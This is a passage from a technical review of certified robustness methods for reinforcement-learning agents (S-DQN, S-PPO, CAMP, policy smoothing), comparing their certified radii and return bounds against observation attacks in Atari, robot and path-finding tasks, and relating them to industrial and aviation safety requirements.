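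In image classification, later work uses diffusion models as denoisers. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and a smoothed classifier can start at the step whose noise level matches σ. Running all the remaining steps is slow, so some versions remove the noise in a single pass. Speed would matter even more for an agent that has to denoise several copies of every frame before acting.

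### Counting votes instead of averaging values

To choose an action, S-DQN creates several noisy copies of the observation. It passes each copy through the denoiser and the Q-network, and records the action with the highest Q-value as a vote. It then takes the action with the most votes. The formula for the certified radius is the one from image classification, with the vote shares of the top two actions as the probabilities.

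Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so the method doesn't have to estimate the range of the Q-values, as CROP-LoAct does. In an example from Sun and colleagues with 100 noisy copies, widening the range from ±3.5 to ±10 cuts CROP-LoAct's radius from 0.086 to 0.007.

Voting also needs few copies for ordinary play. In Pong, S-DQN scored 18.2 with one copy, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with a hundred. Five copies took 9 milliseconds per move and a hundred took 115, whereas CROP's 10,000 copies took several seconds.

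Certification used 100 copies. The table gives the average certified radii when both methods use this number.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN with an ordinary DQN | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |
| CROP with SA-DQN | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0 |
| CROP with RADIAL-DQN | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 copies, Hoeffding's correction is about 12% of the range. Even a unanimous vote then certifies a radius of only 1.16σ, which is 0.116 in Pong and Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN comes close to these limits, so more samples would probably increase its certified radii substantially.

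The same correction puts CROP at a disadvantage. Its best action must lead by more than 24% of the Q-value range to get any certificate, ten times the lead it needs with 10,000 copies. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence of how CROP performs as Wu and colleagues designed it, though they do show that voting works with far fewer samples.

The Pong results also show that a stable action can be a poor one. The smoothed SA-DQN agent has almost the same radius as S-DQN with an ordinary DQN (0.0615 against 0.0619), but it lost every game 21 to 0, while S-DQN won by about 20 points.

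### Scores under a noise-aware attack

A gradient attack computed on clean frames greatly understates a smoothed agent's vulnerability. Sun and colleagues therefore add fresh noise to the attacked frame at every gradient step, pass it through the denoiser and the Q-network, and adjust the perturbation to make the agent's preferred action less likely. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, ordinary projected gradient descent reduced S-DQN's normalised score by an average of 23.6% across the three games, while the noise-aware version reduced it by 61.8%. In RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under the ordinary attack and to zero under the noise-aware one.

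They also adapted PA-AD, an attack in which a learned adversary chooses which direction to push the agent and a gradient step finds the perturbation. The adaptation had a smaller effect here, raising the average reduction from 48.1% to 55.4%.

S-DQN did better than the robust networks at large perturbations, even under the stronger attacks. The next table gives the normalised scores, averaged over the three games.

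| Agent | No attack | 0.01 per pixel | 0.03 per pixel | 0.05 per pixel | PA-AD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.735 | 0.669 |
| S-DQN with an ordinary DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.601 | 0.377 | 0.442 |
| RADIAL-DQN alone | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.337 | 0.210 | 0.248 |

At perturbations of 0.01 per pixel, RADIAL-DQN without smoothing does as well as S-DQN. S-DQN's advantage appears at perturbations many times larger than the 1/255 covered by the certificates for robustly trained networks. Each score averages only five episodes, so small differences mean little.

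The certificates don't guarantee any of these scores. Changing every pixel of even a single 84 × 84 frame by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, while the largest average radius in the previous table is 0.1134. The guarantees therefore cover only a tiny part of the attacks that S-DQN withstands in practice.

Sun and colleagues also varied the noise level of S-DQN built on an ordinary DQN. The attacks in this table change each pixel by up to 0.05 in Pong and Freeway and by up to 0.02 in RoadRunner.

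| σ | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | RoadRunner, clean | RoadRunner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 45,180 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | −20.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 47,480 | 3,460 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 39,200 | 11,160 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.2 | 16,860 | 11,160 |

In Pong, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the score without an attack by less than one point and raises the score under attack by 39 points. Raising σ further makes both scores worse. In Freeway, the last increase in σ reduces crossings by almost eight without an attack and adds almost fourteen under attack. In RoadRunner, it lowers the score without an attack by more than half and brings no gain at this attack size. The denoiser allows a higher σ before clean and robust play conflict, but at some noise level the frame no longer contains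 enough information to restore.

### Certified returns in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner

Sun and colleagues bound the median return using CROP-GRE's percentile bound. This bound applies to the single-draw policy, not to the agent that votes. As with CROP-GRE, Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the bound to adaptive adversaries. The table gives the bounds for three per-step budgets over 2,500 steps, estimated from 1,000 noisy episodes.

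| Game and agent | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Pong, S-DQN with an ordinary DQN | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN smoothed afterwards | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN smoothed afterwards | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 36,200 | 21,612 | 14,001 |

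In Pong, training replaces a vacuous bound with a guaranteed median score of at least 14, and the denoiser alone accounts for most of the gain. The bound is vacuous without this training because the agent loses every point under the smoothing noise even without an attack, so there is no reward to certify.

The last two figures for RoadRunner are not valid certificates. With 1,000 episodes, the percentile bound can cover the median only for budgets up to 2.75σ. At σ = 0.05 and 2,500 steps, this limits ε to 0.00275. The published figures beyond that limit are consistent with interpolating between a lowest sampled return of 14,000 and a second-lowest of 21,800.

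Sun and colleagues make the mistake of subtracting the sampling error from the 50% that defines the median and then converting the result to a lower percentile. They should subtract it after the conversion, because the lower percentile is what they estimate from the sample. The mistake has a smaller effect in Pong and Freeway. At ε = 0.005, their procedure uses about the fifth-lowest return, whereas an exact calculation at 95% confidence permits the second-lowest. The bounds in these games may therefore be slightly too high.

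### S-PPO: smoothing continuous actions

Robot motors take continuous commands, so an agent controlling them cannot choose by a vote among a few actions. S-PPO trains agents for such tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the action, and the agent samples its command from the corresponding normal distribution.

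S-PPO runs the policy network on several noisy copies of the observation, then takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations it outputs. A few extreme outputs hardly affect a median, so it is more reliable than an average when the agent uses few copies. The agent collects its training episodes with this smoothed policy, which the PPO update also optimises. S-PPO needs no denoiser, because PPO agents tolerated Gaussian noise better than DQN agents. After training, the agent uses the median of the means as its action.

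No certified radius can guarantee that a continuous command stays exactly the same, since even a tiny perturbation may change it slightly. Sun and colleagues instead prove that it stays within an interval. If a perturbation has length at most ε, each coordinate of the median command remains between the percentiles

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

of the unattacked outputs. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the middle 38% of the noisy outputs for one joint lie between 0.15 and 0.25, no attack of this size can move the median command outside that interval. The certificate does not say whether a change within the interval is harmless.

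Sun and colleagues compare agents by "action divergence", which is the length of the difference between the upper and lower limits, divided by 2ε. More stable agents have smaller values. In the simulated walking task Walker, S-PPO had a value of 2.93, compared with 5.03 for an ordinary PPO agent smoothed after training. Combining S-PPO with the PPO version of Zhang and colleagues' robust training reduced the value to 1.40. With RADIAL training, however, S-PPO was less stable in Walker than the agent smoothed afterwards, at 8.67 against 7.96.

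They tested the agents in Walker and in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards. PPO's results vary greatly from run to run, so they trained each kind of agent 15 times and reported a median one. The table gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of four attacks that could change each reading by 0.075. "Robust PPO" is Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Agent | Walker | Hopper |
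|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,301 / 275 | 3,321 / 695 |
| Ordinary PPO, smoothed afterwards | 3,582 / 401 | 3,211 / 707 |
| S-PPO | 4,552 / 944 | 3,583 / 995 |
| Robust PPO | 4,329 / 718 | 2,772 / 1,087 |
| Robust PPO, smoothed afterwards | 4,290 / 717 | 2,354 / 1,059 |
| S-PPO with robust training | 4,566 / 4,026 | 2,894 / 1,523 |

Smoothing during training raised the clean reward in both tasks, so noise does not always reduce performance. But S-PPO alone lost most of its reward under the worst attack, and the large gain in Walker came from combining it with robust training. In two other tasks, smoothed training lowered the clean reward, from 6,141 to 5,654 for a four-legged robot and from 5,371 to 5,140 for a running robot.

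The combination also had the best certified medians at larger attack sizes. In Walker over 1,000 steps, its bound fell only from 4,496 to 4,420 as the per-step budget rose from 0.002 to 0.01, while the bound of the robust agent smoothed afterwards fell from 4,159 to 1,839. The bound for S-PPO without robust training stayed at 4,368 up to a budget of 0.008, then dropped to 2,189 at 0.01. Such a drop is typical of a percentile bound. Probably most noisy episodes went well and about one in twenty ended early in a fall, so the bound dropped sharply once the percentile it uses reached the failed episodes.

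Sun and colleagues write that S-PPO agents have higher bounds than their counterparts smoothed after training, but their Hopper results with WocaR, a method that trains on an estimate of the worst-case reward, show the opposite. S-PPO's bound there ranged from 1,691 down to 1,360, compared with 2,076 down to 1,473 for smoothing after training.

### CAMP: turning the radius into a training objective

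S-DQN and S-PPO make the agent play better under noise, but their losses don't include the certified radius. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) try to maximise this radius, which is the largest attack budget B for which policy smoothing guarantees a chosen average return ξ. The radius normally comes from a numerical search, which provides no gradient for training a neural network, so they first need a formula for it.

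Let r₁ be the lowest return in a sample of noisy episodes, and let P(r₁) be the lower confidence limit on the probability of reaching it. The bound on the average return in policy smoothing adds up contributions from all the sampled scores. If every return is at least zero, dropping all contributions except that of r₁ can only lower the bound, so

average return under attack ≥ r₁ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(r₁)) − B/σ )

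The right-hand side is at least ξ as long as

B ≤ σ [ Φ⁻¹(P(r₁)) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁) ]

The substitute radius is the largest perturbation budget B at which a chosen average score is still guaranteed. If a CartPole agent scores at least 120 in all of 10,000 episodes, then P(r₁), the lower bound on its probability of scoring at least 120, is about 0.986 at a 5% error rate. This guarantees an average of at least 60 up to B = 2.21σ and at least 100 up to B = 1.24σ.

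The formula shows how the radius depends on the target, but it is a poor training objective. Because r₁ is the lowest sampled return, every sampled episode reaches it, and P(r₁) depends only on the number of episodes. Training can therefore enlarge the radius only by raising r₁. In one-round Pong, one lost point among 10,000 makes r₁ zero, and the formula then gives no radius. This minimum also has no useful gradient.

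Wang and colleagues therefore turn to a "soft" radius based on the average return J̄ of the noisy agent. If returns lie between J_min and J_max, the average under attack stays at or above ξ for every budget up to

σ [ Φ⁻¹( (J̄ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min) ) − Φ⁻¹( (ξ − J_min)/(J_max − J_min) ) ]

This bound uses only the average return and the range of possible returns. It guarantees that a CartPole agent averaging 190 out of 200 will still average at least 100 under perturbations of size up to 1.64σ. If training raises the agent's average to 198, this radius grows to 2.33σ.

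### From the whole episode to single steps

The average return still depends on complete episodes, while a Q-network learns from single steps. Wang and colleagues reason that an attack on observations can lower the return only by making the agent choose worse actions. They therefore assign each step a local radius, using CROP-LoAct's formula with the optimal noise-averaged Q-values of the top two actions. If every perturbation stays within the local radius at its step, the best action keeps its lead throughout, and the optimal expected return does not fall. A larger lead gives a larger radius, which leads to the robustness loss

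λ max( 0, η − [Q(s + Δ, a₁) − Q(s + Δ, a₂)] )

where Δ is Gaussian noise, a₁ and a₂ are the network's top two actions, η is a target for their difference, and λ sets the weight of the loss. Wang and colleagues set η to the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values in the current batch. No lead within the batch can exceed this target, so the loss practically always pushes the two values further apart.

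The step from local to global radii relies on several assumptions:

- The Q-values must be those of an optimal policy. A trained network only approximates them, and widening the lead of a wrong action makes the mistake more stable.
- The agent must choose by noise-averaged Q-values. Policy smoothing certifies a single-draw policy, which may choose another action even when the average favours a₁.
- The attacker must respect the local radius at every step. An attacker with an episode budget may put the whole budget into the step with the smallest lead.
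- The range of Q-values must stay fixed. Multiplying all Q-values by ten makes the lead ten times as large without changing the radius.

These assumptions affect only the justification for the loss. Wang and colleagues certify the trained agent by policy smoothing with 10,000 noisy episodes, and that certificate holds regardless of the loss used in training. The local radii serve only to guide training, and whether they help must be tested by experiment.

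### Learning from a reference network

Adding the robustness loss to ordinary Q-learning made training unstable because the Q-values became too high. The target for each step includes the highest Q-value at the next step, so a loss that raises the best action's value also raises the targets, which then raise the values further.

CAMP avoids this with two networks, a technique Wang and colleagues call policy imitation. A reference network learns from noisy observations with the usual temporal-difference loss. The primary network, which will later play the game, learns to imitate the reference network's action preferences but does not have to match its Q-values. Its imitation loss is the cross-entropy between the action probabilities given by a softmax over each network's outputs. The robustness loss applies only to the primary network, and only where the reference network also ranks a₁ above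 a₂.

In CartPole and the driving simulation Highway, both networks learn at the same time and take turns playing, each with its own store of past experience. For Atari games, Wang and colleagues train the reference network for 10 million steps, copy it, and then train the copy for another million while the reference stays fixed. The copy's score drops at first because of the new loss, but it recovers within 200,000 steps.

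CAMP roughly doubles the baseline's training time in most environments. Training on one-round Pong took 27.9 hours on a GPU instead of 12.7, and Highway took 13.8 instead of 7.0, but Bank Heist took only 20.1 instead of 19.6.

### Where CAMP raises the certified return

Wang and colleagues compare CAMP with agents trained on noisy observations, as Kumar and colleagues' agents were. In CartPole and Highway, they also test NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration. All agents in a comparison use the same noise level and certification method. The table shows where CAMP's gains over training on noisy observations are clearest. Atari brightness is scaled to between 0 and 1.

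| Environment | Noise levels tested | Gain in certified average return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, latest reading | 0.2 to 1.0 | clear at every noise level, mostly for B from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| CartPole, five readings | 0.2 to 1.0 | up to double at σ = 0.4, for B from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | large at every noise level |
| One-round Pong | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, most visible for B from 0.04 to 0.25 |
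| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, most visible for B from 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | small, most visible for B up to 0.3 |

The factor of two thus comes from one setting in CartPole. NoisyNet did worse than both other methods there, and at σ = 0.2 with a single reading it failed to get a useful certificate.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is smaller for image-based games. They suggest training the primary network on several earlier versions of the reference network instead of only the finished one. The small gains should be read with some caution because, in their instructions for reproducing the work, they warn that DQN training is unstable and that agent quality may vary between machines. Their baseline results also differ from those of Kumar and colleagues, which they attribute to different software and to scaling the pixels before training.

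At large budgets, training can do little to improve the guarantee. With σ = 0.1 and B = 0.4, even a Freeway agent that reached the same score in all 10,000 episodes would be guaranteed less than 4% of that score on average. Most of the useful gain in Freeway must therefore come at the smaller budgets in the stated range.

CAMP's effect on the Q-values is less impressive than its effect on the certificates. Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest lead of the top action over 10,000 games of CartPole. It was zero for both baselines and positive for most CAMP agents, which they take as a sign of better worst-case robustness. But the largest of these minimum leads in all their tests was about 0.0002. At σ = 1.0, such a lead would give a local radius of about 0.00025 if the Q-values were near the middle of a range 1 wide, and a smaller radius if the range were wider. The higher certified returns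 more likely come from wider leads at ordinary steps, which make the agent less likely to choose badly under its own noise.

Under actual attacks, CAMP agents usually kept more of their reward than the baseline agents. In Highway, agents trained only with noise lost much of their score once the episode budget reached 0.4, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. These attacks started using the budget at the first step rather than at a critical moment. As printed, the attack algorithm also adds no smoothing noise when computing the perturbation or when the agent acts. If the experiments followed it, they tested the trained network rather than the noisy policy that the certificate covers.

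CAMP works only with a fixed set of actions. Wang and colleagues mention S-DQN but do not compare the two methods. An agent could use both a denoiser and a loss that widens its best action's lead over the others.

### When the radius grows and the agent fails

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, from May 2026, shows what can happen when training emphasizes the radius too much. Four agents must reach separate goals on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. They share one network, trained with PPO, and each sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. A wrong move by one agent can block the others. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals.

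The study uses two versions of MACER, a method for image classifiers that penalizes certified radii below a target. Post-hoc training uses an existing network as a teacher and trains a new one to have large radii on the observations the teacher encountered. On-policy training applies the penalty while the agents learn from their own episodes. The comparison also includes Adv-PPO, which trains on attacked observations without a radius penalty.

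| Training | Average certified radius | Success without an attack | Success under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| MACER, post-hoc | 0.183 | 59.2% | 8.3% |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER post-hoc | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| Adv-PPO | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with on-policy MACER | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The network with the largest average radius was the worst choice for the task. Its agents often failed to reach their goals, and under the worst attack almost none reached them. With σ = 0.1 and 500 noisy copies, no radius in this experiment could exceed about 0.22, so the network's average of 0.207 means that it chose the same action on nearly every copy of most observations.

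The study attributes the collapse to training only on states the teacher had visited. Small differences from the teacher's behaviour led the agents into other states, for which they had no training. On-policy training avoids this because the agents learn from the states they actually reach. However, when the weight on the radius penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.30 or more, these agents stopped exploring and settled on fixed actions.

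The on-policy penalty raised success under the worst attack from 59.2% to 77.5%, but the average radius rose only from 0.139 to 0.141, much less than the variation between three training runs. The penalty as printed counts top actions over only four noisy copies, and these counts change in jumps, so they give the network no gradient. The code may use probabilities instead. Either way, the certificate cannot explain the gain in success, which may come partly from the extra training on attacked observations.

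The table reports radii for smoothed versions of the networks but success rates for the networks without smoothing. The study deploys the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate, because smoothing any of the five networks at σ = 0.1 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%. Even the smoothed version would have no guarantee against the strongest single-step attack in the main tests, which changes each of the 75 numbers in an observation by 0.2. This perturbation has length 1.73, more than eight times the largest average radius.

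## The cases compared: how large the certified attacks and rewards are

The methods certify different quantities and use different agents, so a larger published number does not always mean a stronger guarantee. The table's last column gives the hardest Atari task for which each method has a bound clearly above the worst possible result.

| Method | What it certifies | Attacker | Policy | Environment | Cost | Most demanding Atari task |
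|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP-LoAct | action at one step | per-step budget, adaptive | averaged | any | 2.5 to 12.5 hours for 10 episodes | Freeway, 500 steps |
| CROP-LoRE | return of every episode from one start | per-step budget, adaptive | averaged | deterministic, can be reset | hours to 5 days | Freeway, 200 steps |
| CROP-GRE | median return | per-step budget, adaptive | single-draw | any | mostly under 3 hours | Freeway, 500 steps |
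| Policy smoothing | average return, or chance of an event | episode budget, adaptive | single-draw | any | 1 to 4 hours for short games | one-round Pong, about 100 steps |
| ReCePS | average return | episode budget, adaptive | single-draw | any | as policy smoothing | no valid gain over policy smoothing |
| S-DQN | action at one step; median return | per-step budget, adaptive | vote for actions, single-draw for returns | any | 12 hours of training, then 1,000 episodes | Pong, 2,500 steps |
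| S-PPO | range of each motor command; median return | per-step budget, adaptive | median for commands, single-draw for returns | any | 15 training runs per type of agent | none, robot tasks only |
| CAMP | average return | episode budget, adaptive | single-draw | any, with a fixed set of actions | 20 to 30 hours of training, then 10,000 episodes | Bank Heist, at small budgets |

For CROP-GRE and the medians of S-DQN and S-PPO, the word "adaptive" relies on the theorem of Kumar and colleagues.

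Papers that report results for the same game may use different versions of it. Kumar and colleagues play Freeway in hard mode for 250 steps, with sticky actions. Wu and colleagues play a version without sticky actions, for 200 or 500 steps. Wang and colleagues use sticky actions in Pong and Freeway but not in Bank Heist. Bank Heist has 18 actions, compared with 6 in Pong and 3 in Freeway. The number of actions doesn't affect policy smoothing, which uses only returns, but a larger number would add branches to a search like CROP-LoRE.

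Freeway returns should also be compared with those of an agent that always presses "up", which is immune to observation perturbations. The three networks that scored 22.2 after smoothing probably did this. At that rate, an agent would make about two crossings in 200 steps, the same return that CROP-LoRE certifies for RADIAL-DQN at ε = 1.2. The largest certified attack on an Atari agent's return may therefore apply to an agent that makes little use of its observations. S-DQN's certified median of 28 crossings is more informative because it exceeds 22.2, the score that always pressing "up" probably earns.

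The most striking bound in the table is S-DQN's for Pong, a certified median of 18 points at ε = 0.005 over 2,500 steps, which is long enough for a good agent to finish a game. Policy smoothing gave a vacuous bound for full Pong. The difference is partly because S-DQN plays better under noise, and partly because Sun and colleagues certify a median rather than an average, as Kumar and colleagues do.

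Suppose an agent scores at least 18 in all of 1,000 noisy games at σ = 0.1. Under the attack, which has an episode budget of 0.005 × √2,500 = 0.25, or 2.5σ, the agent still has at least a 60% chance of scoring at least 18, so its median score is at least 18. But it could lose the other 40% of games 21 to 0, so the same data guarantee an average of only about 2.4. With the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz correction, the guaranteed average falls to about −12.5.

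### Attack sizes in grey levels

Converting a budget into pixels requires the brightness scale. Wu and colleagues rescale pixels to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues keep the scale from 0 to 255 and use noise levels of 12.75 and 25.5, which correspond to 0.05 and 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. Kumar and colleagues do not state their scale, but their attack moves in steps of length 0.01, which fits a scale from 0 to 1 much better than one from 0 to 255.

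An attack of length B that changes n pixel values equally changes each by 255 × B/√n grey levels. An 84 × 84 frame has 84² = 7,056 pixels, so a budget of B = 1 allows a change of about three grey levels to every pixel of one frame. Spread equally over 100 frames, the same budget allows 0.1 per frame, or about 0.3 grey levels per pixel.

The next table applies this conversion to the certificates. The first two rows count each frame once, as Kumar and colleagues do. The other rows treat an observation as four frames, or 28,224 numbers.

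| Certificate | Every pixel, at every step | Every pixel, at one step only | One pixel, at one step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 over 100 steps, for illustration | 0.30 levels | 3.0 levels | 255 levels |
| One-round Pong, σ = 0.1, B = 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 87 |
| S-DQN, Pong, ε = 0.005 for 2,500 steps | 0.008 | 0.38 | 64 |
| CROP-LoAct, Pong, radius at most 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 17 |
| CROP-LoAct, Freeway, radius 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 255 |
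| CROP-LoRE, Freeway, ε = 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 255 |

The budget of 0.34 in the second row is the largest that can be certified with 10,000 sampled episodes at this noise level. The figures for CROP assume that images were shrunk to the usual 84 × 84, since Wu and colleagues give only the original size of the colour images, 210 × 160. Under this assumption, the radius of 1.6 corresponds to 2.4 levels per pixel. It would correspond to 1.3 if the networks read one full colour image, or 4.9 if they read one 84 × 84 greyscale frame.

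Most of these changes are smaller than one grey level, so an 8-bit image cannot represent them. An attacker limited to such images has to change a few pixels by whole levels. A budget of B allows (255B)² one-level changes. For S-DQN in Pong, that is about 4,060 changes over 2,500 steps, or an average of fewer than two of the 28,224 pixel values per step. For one-round Pong with B = 0.34, it is about 7,500 changes, slightly more than the number of pixels in one frame.

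A more useful comparison is with the size of an attack that hides the ball. If the ball covers two pixels and differs from the background by half the brightness range, erasing it from one frame takes a perturbation of length 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. Even if the agent won all 10,000 sampled points, certifying it against this attack would require a noise level of about 0.21. Erasing the ball from 100 frames takes a perturbation of length 7.1. Certifying the agent against that would require a noise level of about 2, twice the range from black to white, and no agent that depends on seeing the ball could play well under that much noise.

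This limit applies to every certificate, including those that use no noise. If an attack can make two situations look the same, the agent cannot respond differently to them. A guarantee of good play under that attack is possible only if the same moves are good enough in both.

### The limit set by the number of episodes

Suppose an agent wins all of its sampled episodes. Its true win rate could still be slightly below 100%, and the size of that uncertainty limits the certificate. With 10,000 episodes and a 5% error rate, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is

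0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997

Since Φ⁻¹(0.9997) ≈ 3.43, the guaranteed win rate stays above one half only for budgets below 3.43σ. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a lower limit of 0.986, which reduces the maximum budget to 2.21σ. The table shows how these maximum budgets grow with the number of episodes. Its times are based on the speed of Kumar and colleagues' runs of one-round Pong.

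| Episodes, all won | Clopper-Pearson | Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.75σ | 1.72σ | 7 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3.43σ | 2.21σ | 1.2 hours |
| 100,000 | 4.01σ | 2.63σ | 12 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 4.53σ | 3.00σ | 5 days |

Doubling the Clopper-Pearson limit from 3.43σ to 6.86σ would take almost a trillion episodes without a loss. Doubling the noise level would also double the largest certified attack, if the agent still won every episode.

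The limit matters less for agents that sometimes lose. With 10 losses in 10,000 episodes, the largest budget is 2.93σ, compared with 3.09σ if the 99.9% win rate were known exactly. With 100 losses, the two figures are 2.26σ and 2.33σ, and with 500 they are 1.61σ and 1.64σ. Playing more episodes would hardly improve the certificate of an agent that wins 95% of the time.

The one-round Pong agents of Wang and colleagues are probably in this position. They won about 90% of points when trained and tested without noise. If they win as often at σ = 0.1, their guaranteed win rate falls below one half at a budget of about 0.13 and is about 12% at a budget of 0.25, the upper end of the range where CAMP's gain is most visible.

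### What longer episodes do to the bound

The total ℓ2 norm of an attack that perturbs every step equally grows with the square root of the number of steps, so an episode budget of σ allows only about 0.045σ per step over 500 steps and 0.02σ per step over 2,500.

Going from 100 steps to 2,500 therefore makes the largest certified per-step attack five times smaller. At σ = 0.1 with 10,000 perfect episodes, it falls from 0.034 to 0.007, or from 0.10 to 0.02 grey levels per pixel of each new frame. Running more episodes cannot make up for this, because certifying an attack five times as large would take more than 10⁶⁵ of them. The agent would instead have to tolerate five times as much noise.

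CROP-LoRE avoids this square-root penalty because perturbations below the radius at each state do not change the action, however many there are. Its Freeway bound of 2 points at ε = 1.2 and σ = 0.75 covers attacks with a total length of 1.2 × √200 ≈ 17, or about 23σ. Policy smoothing would guarantee practically nothing against attacks of that size.

Kumar and colleagues expected that certifying the return directly would cover larger attacks than certifying each action, because some changed actions do no harm. Which method covers more depends on how the attacker spreads the perturbation across the episode. In Pong, the per-step radii reach at most 0.07 at the noise levels that suit most agents. A certificate for the whole episode can cover a perturbation of up to 0.34 in a single frame at σ = 0.1, about five times as much. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, the episode certificate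 covers less than 0.07 per step once an episode exceeds about 24 steps. But the per-step method would benefit only if its radius stayed at 0.07 at every important step, and in Pong the radius shrinks in every rally.

Wu and colleagues describe CROP-LoRE's bounds as much tighter than those from methods that smooth a whole trajectory. The Freeway results support this, but in Pong CROP-LoRE gives bounds above zero only for small attacks.

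### Three causes of small bounds

A bound can be small because noise makes the agent play badly, because the proof allows for a worse game than the real one, or because the sample is too small. Suppose an agent wins 9,900 of 10,000 points played with noise at σ = 0.1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.25. The guaranteed win rate is then 41%. If we knew the true rate was exactly 99%, the guarantee would be 43%, so sampling error lowers it by only two percentage points.

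The noise level matters far more. If the agent won 99% of points at the higher noise level of σ = 0.2, the guarantee would be 86%, and even if it won only 90%, the guarantee would be 51%. Training for noise is therefore the most promising way to improve certificates without using more information about the game. S-DQN's denoiser shows that large gains are possible in Atari games, though CAMP's gains there have been small.

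The sampling loss is the easiest to reduce. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a Clopper-Pearson limit would raise S-DQN's maximum certified radius from 1.16σ to 1.89σ, with the same 100 noisy copies and the same error rate.

The loss from the worst-case proof is harder to measure, because nobody knows the most damaging attack on a real Atari agent. The Freeway agent that always presses "up" shows how large this loss can be. No attack lowers its score, but the guarantee from policy smoothing still approaches zero as the attack budget grows. Neither more samples nor better training can close this gap.

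Closing the gap requires more information about the agent or the game, such as the Q-values and the resettable simulator that CROP-LoRE uses. Wu and colleagues also suggest extending their action certificates from one step to several consecutive steps. In Pong, these steps could cover the ball's final approach to the paddle.

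## What a reward certificate says about safe behaviour

Policy smoothing can certify a limit on the rate of safety violations, such as collisions, forbidden commands or a robot leaving its permitted area. If violations occur at rate p in noisy episodes without an attack, the upper bound of Kumar and colleagues limits their rate under attack to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ).

Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 0.1% of unattacked episodes. Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) ≈ −3.09, an adversary with B = σ can raise that rate to at most Φ(−2.09) ≈ 1.8%, and one with B = 2σ to at most Φ(−1.09) ≈ 14%. When the rate is estimated from a sample, the table uses the rate's 95% upper confidence limit.

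| Violations without an attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | 46% |
| 10 in 10,000 episodes | 2.7% | 18% | 53% |
| none in 10,000 episodes | 0.8% | 8% | 33% |

### Comparison with published safety requirements

Industrial safety engineers grade protective systems, such as an automatic shutdown valve, by how often they may fail when needed. A guide from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists safety integrity levels 1 to 4, which require fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demands, respectively. If each episode counts as a demand, a violation rate of 0.1% meets level 2, the certified 1.8% meets only level 1, and 14% meets none.

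To guarantee level 2 under an attack with B = σ, the agent must have a violation rate below 0.044% when it is not attacked. Establishing this takes about 6,800 episodes without a violation. At B = 2σ, the same guarantee takes about 395,000. Both numbers of episodes are feasible in a fast simulator, though in image-based games these attack budgets usually cover only tiny changes.

Aviation is far stricter. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to occur in the total operating life of all aircraft of a type. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one system-related accident per 10 million hours and divides it among 100 possible causes of a fatal accident, which gives a limit of one per billion hours for each cause. With one-hour episodes, certifying this rate at B = σ would take more than two trillion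 episodes without a violation.

Aircraft engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts and their backups, instead of testing the system long enough to measure it. This works when the backups fail independently. Neural networks may not fail independently, because one perturbation can harm several of them, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

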